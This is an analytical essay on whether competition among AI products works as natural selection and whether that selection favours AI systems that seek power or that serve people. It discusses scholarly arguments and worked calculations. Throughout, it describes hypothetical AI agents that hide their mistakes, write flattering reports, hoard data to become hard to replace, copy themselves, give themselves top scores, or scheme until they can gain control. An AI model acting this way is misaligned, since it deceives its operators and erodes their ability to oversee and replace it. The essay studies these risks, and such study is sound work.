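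Argentina's government proposed a bill that would make human shareholders optional in companies run by AI agents, though a human would still be liable for the debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A company without shareholders could reinvest everything it earned, because nobody would be entitled to a dividend. In August, after objections, the government decided to change the provisions on automated companies while the bill was before the Senate, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

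Legal scholars disagree about whether to give AI systems control of assets. Arbel and colleagues propose "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run, partly because an agent that controls money and computing power has something to lose if a court fines it. They expect badly governed A-corps to squander their resources and run out of computing power, while better-organised ones survive. But an agent could also use those assets to run more copies of itself. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be disastrous, and recommend that natural persons stay in control.

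### Who is responsible for an agent's payments

Tomašev and colleagues observe that today's economic infrastructure serves only individual people and companies, so an agent usually pays from an account held by its user or the user's employer. Banks have to identify their customers under "Know Your Customer" rules, so they can trace the payment to an account holder.

That doesn't necessarily reveal which agent made the payment or who instructed it. Arbel and colleagues want a comparable link between every action by an AI system and a responsible human. An agent in an A-corp would need the company's digital certificate to spend the company's money, and the certificate would identify the human owners. Cryptocurrency is harder to trace, because any software that holds the key to a wallet can spend from it, and the wallet doesn't have to carry anyone's name.

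*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. Under ordinary property law, the system's earnings would presumably belong to the owner's heirs. But heirs who didn't know about the system couldn't collect them, and if it were allowed to rent more servers, it could spend the surplus on copies of itself.

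## When does market competition between AI systems become natural selection?

The minimal definition of natural selection that biologists use is broad enough to include competition between AI products, or even between vacuum cleaners. It doesn't specify who or what does the selecting, and most of the disagreement about AI is over that question. If buyers and developers choose which systems to copy, the process resembles the breeding of dogs or wheat. But if systems spread without anyone choosing them, as when an agent keeps renting servers after its owner dies, the process resembles evolution in the wild, which often produces selfish behaviour.

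### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that are together enough for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring tend to share their parents' success or failure at reproducing (heredity). None of these conditions requires genes, so biologists and philosophers have also applied them to languages, tools and software.

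AI products vary in many ways. For example, agents that handle broadband complaints differ in their instructions, their tools, the model they run on and how soon they offer a refund. But selection can only act on differences that exist. If every agent on sale runs on a model that misunderstands regional accents, a broadband company can't fix that problem by switching vendors.

Fitness is the average number of copies a variant leaves in the next round of selection. For an AI agent that handles complaints, each contract might count as a copy, and a round might be the time between renewals. Fitness varies if agents that settle complaints faster win more contracts, but it hardly varies among bin-collection systems that town councils keep for twenty years.

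Heredity depends on the vendor, who may give an agent's successor the same instructions or train it on the agent's conversations. Successful traits can still be lost. Suppose an agent wins contracts because callers love its patience, which came from the base model and not from the vendor's instructions. If the vendor moves to another base model, the next version may be brusque.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, and concluded that selection would tend to make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but think the conclusion doesn't follow. They point out that ordinary markets meet the conditions too, because products vary, most of them descend from earlier products, and consumers' purchases determine which lines continue. So we can't predict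 much about which traits will spread just from knowing that the conditions hold.

### How fast an advantage spreads

The discrete replicator equation gives the speed of selection:

next share = present share × fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose a new variant of the complaints agent has 1% of all contracts. Each of its contracts leads to 1.1 contracts in the next round, while each of its rivals' contracts leads to one. Average fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, so the variant's share in the next round is 0.01 × 1.1 ÷ 1.001, or just under 1.1%. The ratio of its contracts to its rivals' starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10% a round, so the variant reaches half of all contracts after ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds.

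The variant takes four years to win half the market if rounds are monthly, eleven months if they are weekly, and 48 years if buyers reconsider only once a year, as with the tax-filing systems. Most of the rise comes late. After 24 rounds the variant has only 9% of contracts, and a competitor could easily dismiss it.

A plateau gives small advantages time to add up. The leading models on OpenRouter held first place for only a few months, so a model with a 10% advantage in each monthly round of selection would have gained very little before a new release overtook it. Over a five-year plateau, the same advantage would be enough for a model to take over most of a market.

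A smaller starting share causes a further delay. A variant with 0.01% of contracts would need about 97 rounds to reach half the market, twice as long. Lo and Zhao (2026) call this delay the seed penalty in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, which uses a rule of the same form to study two lineages after their environment changes. Selection can't spread a better variant that nobody has produced.

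The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts. According to *The evolutionary traverse*, a paper on economic growth, such models usually assume that firms neither innovate nor imitate one another, so the economy changes only because some firms grow at others' expense. *The evolutionary traverse* adopts these assumptions for convenience, but they fit AI badly. If rivals copy the complaints agent's best ideas, so that its advantage shrinks by a tenth every round, from 10% to 9% to 8.1% and so on, its share of contracts levels off at about 2.6%.

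Lo and Zhao's results suggest that learning can matter much more than selection. If a poorly adapted lineage closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour each generation, and passes on the improvement, it closes just over half the original gap in seven generations. It can do this even if no well-adapted lineage exists to replace it. A lineage that also tries several variants of itself and keeps the best one improves even faster. In the easiest version of their model, a single variant closes half of the remaining gap on average, and the best of ten closes 91%. As the lineages become more alike, the fitness differences between them shrink and selection has less effect.

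AI developers constantly learn and search, so the direction in which they try to improve their products probably matters more than which vendor is growing. But at this stage the model assumes that learning and search both lead towards the right behaviour.

### Traits that nobody selected

Selection on one trait can also change another. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold described this with an equation for the change in the average of each trait:

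Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ lists the average of each trait, and β measures how strongly selection acts directly on each one. G is a table of how much inherited variation each trait has (the variances) and how much the traits vary together (the covariances).

Suppose one trait is how often a complaints agent stops to ask a manager for approval, and another is how readily it reports its own mistakes. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, which means that agents that ask for approval more often also tend to report more mistakes. Buyers find the requests tiresome, so selection on asking for approval is −0.5. They pay no attention to the reporting of mistakes, so selection on that is zero. Then:

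change in asking for approval = 1 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.5

change in reporting mistakes = 0.8 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0 = −0.4

Agents become much less likely to report mistakes, although no buyer wanted that. Buyers who noticed could keep reporting constant by also selecting for it with a strength of 0.4, but requests for approval would then fall by only 0.18 instead of 0.5.

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised a concern of this kind in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that animal and plant breeders selected for traits that didn't affect people's control over reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may itself weaken control. In the terms of the equation, they expect capability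 and controllability to covary negatively.

Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs are no harder to control than before. That is a good reason to doubt that the covariance is always negative. It is less useful for predicting how agents will behave, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent with passwords and a budget has many ways to act against its user's wishes. Developers can also change the covariance. A cattle breeder mostly has to live with the correlations in the herd, but a developer who discovers that terse agents hide mistakes can train a terse agent that reports them.

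### More and less Darwinian evolution

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to features such as how accurately their members copy themselves and how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics. Populations range from typical cases to ones that barely qualify, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves but have no source of mutations, and empires, which grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

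Boudry and Friederich use this framework to argue that AI development is a poor example of Darwinian evolution. The table compares AI products with a typical animal population.

| Feature | Animals in the wild | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by developers or their software |
| Inheritance | From parents | From earlier versions, rivals and open-weight models |
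| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from one reworded instruction to a new base model |
| Reasons for success | Largely the animal's own traits | The system's traits, but also advertising, bundling and existing contracts |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Buyers, developers and regulators choose, sometimes through software |

Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens as AI developers share improvements across lineages. This is true of the lineages themselves. In the example with imitation, the vendor with the good idea never won more than 2.6% of contracts. But the idea spread to every rival, and faster than it could have if the vendor had needed to drive them all out of business. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that bacteria also acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from quite different bacteria, and this makes them more dangerous.

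Copying between lineages is reassuring only if the people doing it know what they are copying. A vendor who borrows one sentence from a rival's instructions probably knows, but one who trains a model on the rival's answers may also copy habits that neither company has noticed.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers have some understanding of what a change will do, and can redesign a system from scratch without going through a long series of small improvements. They can also choose what to keep, so even if the variation were completely random, selection by someone with a purpose would produce different results from selection by famine and disease.

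### The comparison with domestication

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. An animal population that escapes this control becomes feral.

Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as well as wolves, but breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. AI development clearly fits the broad meaning, which includes breeding, but his prediction of selfishness depends on a narrower meaning, in which nobody guides the process. They consider AI systems domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop and release. For example, GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

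They acknowledge that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. A system that escaped human control also wouldn't necessarily undergo blind selection. If it could redesign itself, it might plan its own evolution, which would be dangerous for other reasons.

Boudry and Friederich also use the history of two risky technologies to argue that fierce competition needn't make products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards and accidents were expensive. For example, Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced,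 even counting its accidents, although some critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards.

These examples show that competition can reward safety, but both industries had strict regulators and failures that were hard to hide. An airliner crash is public, investigators look for the cause, and every airline that flies the same aircraft can learn from what they find. But if an AI agent wrongly rejects one refund in fifty, most of the people affected may never find out about the mistake.

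Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list its possible failures as they can for a reactor, and even its developers don't understand in detail how it works. On the second, Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history, breeders domesticated plants and animals without knowing any genetics, though the results sometimes went wrong. For example, some potato varieties became poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

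### Who decides what to copy

Much of the debate that followed used terms from the *PNAS* paper. Its abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder settings, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, was an ecosystem setting. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

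Boudry responded with a commentary in *PNAS* in July, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied. Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution of AI dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close current AI is to such evolution.

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A developer may select a model for docility, but a social platform may then select its descendants for engagement, or criminals may select them for getting past filters.

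Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced domestic breeds without any central programme. Variety among breeders may help, because if people select for many different things, no single type of AI is likely to take over. If a company breeds an AI system to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

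The point about variety is weaker than it looks. Vendors of AI products may well build on the same three general models, whereas medieval dog owners had a wider stock to choose from. Buyers in different industries may also rely on the same few measures, such as benchmark scores and cost per task. Many buyers using the same measures would have much the same effect as one. *The sterile society*, a paper on human institutions, argues that intense selection on such measures drives systems towards a narrow range of designs.

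The cigarette comparison is fair about blame, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will spread. Whether or not "blind" is the right word, the addictive system would still take users from the others.

Automation makes it harder to say who is selecting. Suppose the broadband company runs twenty versions of its agent's instructions at once. Software sends more complaints to whichever version closes them at the lowest cost, and every night an AI model writes new versions based on the best three. A manager chose the criterion, but nobody reads the instructions. A version that wore callers down until they hung up would do very well, because an abandoned complaint costs little to close.

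The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a real system that resembles this one. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and the versions that do well on programming tests become the parents of later ones. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem setting, while Boudry regards it as breeding because people chose the tests.

Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a category between deliberate breeding and natural selection. It occurs when farmers keep their best animals each year and gradually change the breed without intending to. Most competition between AI products is probably unconscious selection too. Buyers choose systems for their own reasons, such as a lower price, and their choices change the population of systems in ways no buyer planned. The buyers still act as breeders, but they control only the traits they measure.

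Market competition between AI systems becomes natural selection when successful systems are copied without anyone deding to copy them. An agent that could earn money, rent servers and start modified versions of itself would meet this condition, even if it began as an ordinary product. Similarly, domestication isn't always a one-way process, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that became feral.

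In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that distinguishing the two settings requires measurable thresholds. They suggest checking whether agents can start new instances, which prompts, memories or code persist, how these change, what pressures select among them, and which outside resources the agents can access. The broadband company's system already has persistent instructions, a source of variation and a selection pressure. But it can't obtain its own computing power, so the company could end the process by closing an account.

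A gene has "interests" only in the sense that its effects determine how common it becomes. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that a deployed language model has nothing comparable, since its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That is usually true of a single running copy, but it may not be true of a lineage. If agents that conceal their mistakes keep more contracts, and vendors reuse the instructions from the contracts they keep, then concealment affects what gets copied, even if no agent wants anything.

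### Whether breeders can see rare failures

Breeders can only select against traits they notice. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) objects to the domestication argument mainly because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that all breeders worked this way until recently.

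Suppose a complaints agent makes a disastrous mistake, such as publishing a customer's bank details, once in every 100,000 complaints. A buyer who tries it on 10,000 complaints has about a 90% chance of not seeing the mistake. The buyer would need to test about 300,000 complaints to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A broadband company with 200,000 complaints a month would expect to see it twice in the first month of use.

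The agent may still spread even if every customer who suffers such a mistake leaves. Suppose it wins 10% more contracts per round than its rivals, and each contract involves 1,000 complaints a round. About 1% of its contracts end this way each round, so its fitness is 1.1 × 0.99, or 1.089. It takes about 54 rounds to go from 1% of the market to half, instead of the 48 it would take if no customers left. If each contract involved 10,000 complaints a round, nearly 10% of customers would leave each round and the agent's share would slowly shrink.

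The calculation assumes that customers react only to their own bad experiences. If one leak made every customer leave, as a crash might ground an entire type of aircraft, the agent would disappear much sooner. Publicity about failures therefore strongly affects selection.

Searching harder for improvements doesn't solve the problem. When Lo and Zhao give the evaluator in their model a mistaken target, the lineage keeps improving by the evaluator's measure while settling on the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants only gets it there faster. Selection on real outcomes can correct the population, but this may take a long time. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a related limit on self-improving agents, which can get only as good as the tests that score them.

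Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect method of control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. AI systems have already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions to do so. In their reply, Müller and colleagues present this as a possible route to uncontrolled evolution, but they don't claim that evolution produced the behaviour. Boudry expects something more like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side has won permanently.

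The same effect can occur in an ordinary testing department, even if no system tries to escape. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants have a dangerous defect, and a test catches 80 of them. The share of defective variants falls from 10% to about 2%. If the test missed the other 20 by chance, running it again would catch about 16 more. But if it missed them because their defect appears only in situations the test doesn't include, it would miss them again, along with every descendant that inherited the defect.

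## Does selection favour systems that seek power?

Selection can favour power-seeking, but only in AI systems capable of it, and only if the behaviour gains a system more copies than it loses when buyers notice. Several people expect power-seeking to be common, for different reasons. Dan Hendrycks bases his argument on competition between many systems, Paul Christiano on what training can and can't tell apart, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro on how a good planner would behave even without rivals. People often merge these arguments, but evidence against one may not affect the others.

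### Competition and selfish traits

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will push companies to hand over decisions as well as tasks to AI systems. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, but stop checking after months without needing to correct anything. Once an AI has written good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year, the firm can simply ask it for a new campaign. Open-ended tasks like this need wider permissions, so the firm may give the AI access to a bank account or the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to hand over this control lose business to competitors.

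Hendrycks then argues that selection acts on the systems that do this work. He relies on Lewontin's three conditions, and adds that competition will weaken developers' safety measures, so that their intentions have less and less effect on which systems spread. His evidence is the history of AI. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, which performs far better but which nobody understands in detail. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems were more selfish.

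The last premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense. Such behaviour needn't be intentional. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, without thinking about their genes. Hendrycks expects selfishness to help AI systems spread in several ways. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of an agent that never breaks it, and a few more. An agent that only appears useful can also win customers. A company is less likely to drop an agent it has built into its daily operations than one it can easily switch off. An agent that gains resources can do more for its owner, which leads to wider adoption, or it might pressure people to keep using it.

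This definition of selfishness covers much more than power-seeking. Hendrycks writes that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, the tax-filing systems described earlier are selfish if they put accountants out of work, even though they only fill in forms. So selection could favour selfishness in this sense without producing any system that acts to gain influence.

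The point about extra options also has a gap. For example, an agent might set prices for a freight broker, which buys transport from lorry owners and sells it to factories and shops. If the agent is willing to invent rival offers, it has an extra way to push down a lorry owner's price. This is an advantage only as long as lorry owners can't tell which agents bluff. Once they learn that an agent does, they'll stop believing its real offers, and they may give better rates to a broker whose agent never lies.

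A plateau would weaken another part of the argument. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity, one of the reasons animals cooperate, makes sense between partners of similar ability, but he expects it to fail once AI systems are far more capable than people and have little to gain from them. If progress levelled off before that point, people would still own the chips, pay the bills and sign the contracts. He also imagines millions of AI generations passing within a human lifetime, but a broker that reviews its software once a year would allow only a few dozen generations in that time.

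### What training can't tell apart

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes how training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps refining those that score well. Some policies might aim at influence for its own sake. They would also score well, because doing the job well is a good way for a system to gain influence.

This argument depends on how common influence-seeking policies are among those that score well, and Christiano writes that he doesn't know how common they are. Influence-seekers don't have to outperform systems that simply do their job. If one in a hundred high-scoring policies seeks influence, choosing by score leaves the proportion at one in a hundred.

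Christiano worries because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He is reassured that training changes policies gradually, so a policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if it still understands the goal imperfectly then, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a little more understanding would. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

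Testing AI systems for good behaviour could increase the share that seek influence, because those systems have a strong reason to learn what testers want to see. A test reduces that share only if it fails a larger proportion of influence-seekers than of honest systems. Suppose 1% of candidate systems seek influence and pass every test, while each test wrongly fails 10% of the honest ones. After twenty tests, influence-seekers make up nearly 8% of the remaining systems. If each test also caught 20% of the influence-seekers, their share would fall to about 0.1%.

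Christiano thinks the same thing can happen in an economy, where trial and error by engineers takes the place of training. His examples of influence-seeking patterns include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He writes that these patterns tend to expand unless competition or a deliberate effort stops them. Hendrycks treats competition as the cause of the problem, but on Christiano's account it can also be part of the remedy. Both may be right. Freight brokers competing with each other are pushed to give their agents more authority, but if vendors also compete to supply those agents, a broker can replace one that takes too much.

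### Planning without selection

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable planner would try to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its ultimate goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system can't pursue its goal after somebody switches it off. In his example, a robot built only to play chess would resist shutdown because it can't win games while it is off. The argument applies even to a single system that is never copied. Researchers now call this idea instrumental convergence.

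Selection doesn't need a planner. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) recalls Goethe's poem in which a sorcerer's apprentice chops an enchanted broom in two with an axe and both halves keep fetching water. The brooms have no plan, but if they varied and the apprentice kept chopping, the ones left would be the hardest to destroy.

If power-seeking comes from selection, it should build up over many rounds, in products whose earlier versions gained from it, and buyers could reverse it by changing what they reward. A new agent could seek power as soon as it is deployed, even with no earlier versions, if the behaviour comes from planning instead.

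Instrumental convergence is also easy to overstate, because a resource can be useful for a goal without being worth the effort of acquiring it. Control of the broker's bank account might help a freight agent, but not in the ten minutes it has to agree a price for twelve pallets to Leeds. A longer task or a vaguer instruction, such as to increase profits over the next year, would give the agent more time to benefit from such a resource.

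Heylighen (2026) rejects the idea altogether in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A system that pursued one goal above everything else would have to evaluate more possible actions than any computer could handle, so he thinks no real intelligence can work that way. This is a good argument against a perfect maximiser, but an agent can see that resources are useful without calculating every consequence, as people do when they save money.

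### Which systems could seek power

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the kind of system whose power-seeking would be a serious danger. It must be highly capable at important tasks and able to plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It must also have strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents what it could achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

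Many purpose-built systems lack at least one of these abilities. A system that reads mammograms doesn't plan. A chess program plans extremely well, but its model of the world contains only a chessboard, so it can't represent the person who might unplug it. The simplest freight-pricing systems have neither ability, because they are formulas that calculate a price from a route, a weight and a date.

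A freight agent built on a general model, by contrast, starts with knowledge from a vast amount of text about companies, contracts, rivals and obsolete software. The agent doesn't need most of this knowledge to set prices, but the base model includes it. The vendor largely determines how far the agent can use it for planning by deciding what the agent remembers, how long its tasks last and which tools it can use. If a plateau leaves many specialised products running on a few general models, even products with very narrow jobs may have strategic awareness, so a short memory and few permissions would be much more reassuring than a narrow job description.

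Carlsmith's conditions concern ability, and a system that meets them may still have no motive to seek power.

### Which motives survive training

The behavioural selection model is one way to predict an AI system's motives. It treats the system's decisions as the result of many learned patterns, each of which makes certain actions more likely. Training strengthens the patterns behind actions that scored well. A motive is fit if acting on it leads the training process, and the developers who decide what to release, to keep it. In this model, a system has a motive for high scores if it tends to choose the actions it predicts will lead to high scores, whatever is going on inside it.

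Very different motives can be equally fit if they produce the same behaviour in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines systems that aim to be selected, or aim at something that leads directly to selection, such as a high score. It contrasts them with schemers, which aim at some later result and treat selection as a means to it. In the essay, "influence" means a motive's effect on how the AI system behaves after release, not control of money or computing power.

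Developers might distinguish some of these motives with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the system control over its own training in an isolated setting and watch what it does. The table shows how a freight agent driven purely by each motive would probably behave.

| Motive | What the agent aims at | Behaviour in an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the job | Good prices for the broker | Leaves its score alone |
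| Reward-seeking | A high score on the current task | Gives itself the highest score, even if developers then won't release it |
| Deployment influence-seeking | Being the version that developers release | Leaves its score alone, to stay in the running |
| Scheming | Something later, such as lasting control of money, with release as a means | Leaves its score alone, to stay in the running |

Reward-seekers are the easiest to catch, provided they believe the offer. But if developers respond by training against the behaviour, they may get an agent that has learned to distrust such offers, or one that cares about being released and hides it. Developers could instead release a system they know is flawed, or hold it back and fall behind their competitors. Redwood Research fears that competition will push developers to keep training until the warning signs disappear. If AI progress levelled off,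 a delay would probably set them back less, since their rivals would have little new to release either.

An agent that wants to be selected doesn't necessarily want power. A freight-pricing agent, for example, may care only about being selected for the next release, which it can achieve by pricing freight well. A schemer might behave identically for years, but would take any safe opportunity to gain lasting control.

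It's unclear whether training is more likely to produce schemers or agents that just want to be selected. A schemer has to keep working out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal. Since this extra reasoning always leads to good behaviour in training, training may remove it and leave an agent that just wants to be selected. But there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting to be selected, and most of them would lead to the same good behaviour in training.

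Wanting to be selected could also turn into wanting power. An agent that has secured its release has little left to gain in the short term, so even a slight concern for the long term might start to guide its decisions. Redwood Research points out that developers can't select against a system that has total control. These arguments are speculative and concern idealised motives, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that such systems will arise. If AI progress levelled off, they might stay harmless for longer because their abilities would hardly grow, but their owners could still give them more permissions every year.

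### Does anything reward a system for lasting?

Drexler (2025) objects in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that AI development doesn't select for survival. An animal lives or dies as a whole, and all its ancestors reproduced, so evolution has made self-preservation fundamental to its behaviour. AI developers select parameters that reduce errors, designs that learn efficiently, training methods that work reliably and data that lead to the behaviour they want. None of this rewards a particular system for continuing to exist. Even a useless intermediate version of a model provides information that improves the next one, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing.

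Drexler argues that this process, by default, produces systems that apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task. Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and he thinks their values come from that need. Language models instead produce things for people and get their goals from prompts.

These are good reasons not to expect a newly trained model to have an animal's will to live. They are less convincing for a product that has been through many rounds of sales, because a vendor that bases each new version on the contracts it kept also selects for whatever made those customers stay.

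In a note, Drexler lists economic pressures on AI systems and companies as one possible source of goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour, and warns "beware!" He also mentions imitation, since language models learn from text about people who want to stay alive and gain power. He calls such behaviour contingent, meaning that it depends on particular conditions and design choices, so people can address it by changing them.

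Useful agents may also need something like wants. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes this argument about behaviour. For example, an agent that has to deliver 300 loads during a port strike must return to that aim each time a plan fails, and if it does so reliably, it acts much as if it wants the loads delivered. One objection in the discussion was that a person can plan the destruction of the world without wanting it. The reply was that the original question was whether a planner could succeed without wanting anything. That seems a fair answer, but wanting to deliver loads may be very different from wanting power.

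### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He didn't see why such an extreme conclusion should rest on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. He wanted any model to account for people copying and recommending the AI systems that please them. He suggested that few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He also wanted the model to allow for contracts that reward an AI system for good results.

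The first point is much the same as the one Boudry and Friederich make with their comparison to domestication. Hendrycks partly answers it by arguing that a system can please people by only appearing useful. He notes that when people try to reward an AI system for being right, they actually reward it for saying what they think is right.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own descendants, with directed changes in place of biology's random mutations. In this model, deception spreads if it raises a system's fitness above the level its real usefulness would justify. Using objective criteria to decide which systems reproduce reduces this risk.

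A much simpler calculation shows why objective criteria help. Suppose a freight agent can spend an hour of computing on finding better prices, which saves the broker $100, or on writing flattering reports, which adds $150 to the savings it reports but saves nothing. A broker who looks only at the reports will prefer the agent that writes flattering ones. If the broker bases part of its judgement on audited savings, the better prices still count for $100, but the flattery counts only in the unaudited part. The broker will prefer the agent that finds better prices once audited savings make up more than a third of the judgement.

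Contracts are harder to apply to AI systems than Cowen suggests. In the standard theory, an employer can get the best possible result from a worker who doesn't mind risk by charging the worker a fixed fee and letting them keep the rest of what they earn. The worker then bears the full cost of any mistake. An AI system owns nothing, so it can't pay a fee or bear a loss, and the contract binds its vendor instead. This gives the vendor a reason to remove behaviour that costs the broker money, but only if the broker can show that it happened.

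### How power-seeking might spread in a freight agent

Suppose the freight agent emails customers, negotiates with lorry owners and keeps notes on what each customer will pay. One version stores the most useful notes in its own memory instead of in the broker's database, so a broker that replaced it would lose some customers. This behaviour could spread only if all of the following were true.

| Condition | In the freight agent | Where someone could notice |
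|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The agent chooses where to keep its notes | The broker, when setting its permissions |
| Variation | Some versions hoard notes and others don't | The vendor, when comparing what two versions record after the same week's work |
| Inheritance | The vendor reuses instructions, memories or training data from successful versions | The vendor, when reviewing what it carries over |
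| Payoff | Brokers renew more often because leaving would be costly | The broker, when trying out a rival or working for a week without the agent |
| Low risk of discovery | Few brokers find out, or few of them mind | The broker, through an audit or a warning from another broker |

Buyers would notice bad prices from an agent much sooner than they would notice where it keeps its notes. A freight broker can compare its margin on each load with last month's, and can ask another broker for a quote on the same route. It has no similar routine check on the notes, and might find out where they are only when it tried to stop using the agent.

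Suppose hoarding increases contracts in the next round by 6% but loses 1% because the broker's staff make mistakes without the notes, leaving a net advantage of 5%. If brokers who discover the habit drop the agent, hoarding stops spreading once they discover it in more than about 4.8% of contracts per round. A check that detects hoarding half the time would be enough if brokers used it on one contract in ten each round.

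If they discover only 1%, the agent's fitness is 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04 times that of an ordinary agent. Its share of contracts would then take about 119 rounds to grow from 1% to half. If brokers renew once a year, that is more than a century, far longer than any plausible plateau. But a vendor might also compare versions automatically every week by how many brokers keep using them. If the habit had the same advantage in those comparisons, it could become dominant in the vendor's own product in just over two years.

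Inheritance has to be very reliable too. With an advantage of about 4%, the habit declines if more than 3.8% of copies lose it each round, for instance because the vendor has moved them to a new base model. When models are improving quickly, vendors change base models often and may lose such habits by accident. On a plateau they would have less reason to change, which could help both harmful and useful habits survive.

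All this could happen even if the agent wasn't hoarding notes in order to stay. The habit might have begun as a way to save time, and selection would still spread it. The agent's motive would matter once the broker insisted on having every note in its own database. An agent with only the habit would then be as easy to replace as any other, but one that planned to keep its position would look for another way to become indispensable.

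The vendor might not want to remove the behaviour, since it brings in renewals. If the vendor knowingly kept it, the vendor would be the one seeking power, like the tax-software company that makes its clients' records hard to export.

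## When does selection favour systems that serve people?

Selection favours systems that serve people if people can recognise those systems and give them help that other systems don't get and can't easily replace. This is the central result of a model that Lo and Zhao completed in November 2026. The model partly meets Cowen's request, because people's responses to AI systems affect which ones multiply, but it also shows that this effect can easily disappear.

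### A lineage that can fail all at once

A line of AI agents might order stock for pharmacies, with thousands of copies sharing the same weights and servers. Each copy can put everything it earns into running more copies, or give up part of its earnings to track national medicine shortages, which helps patients but brings in no money. Lo and Zhao call copies that only expand "self-directed" and copies that do something like tracking shortages "aligned". A plainer word for "aligned" here is "serving".

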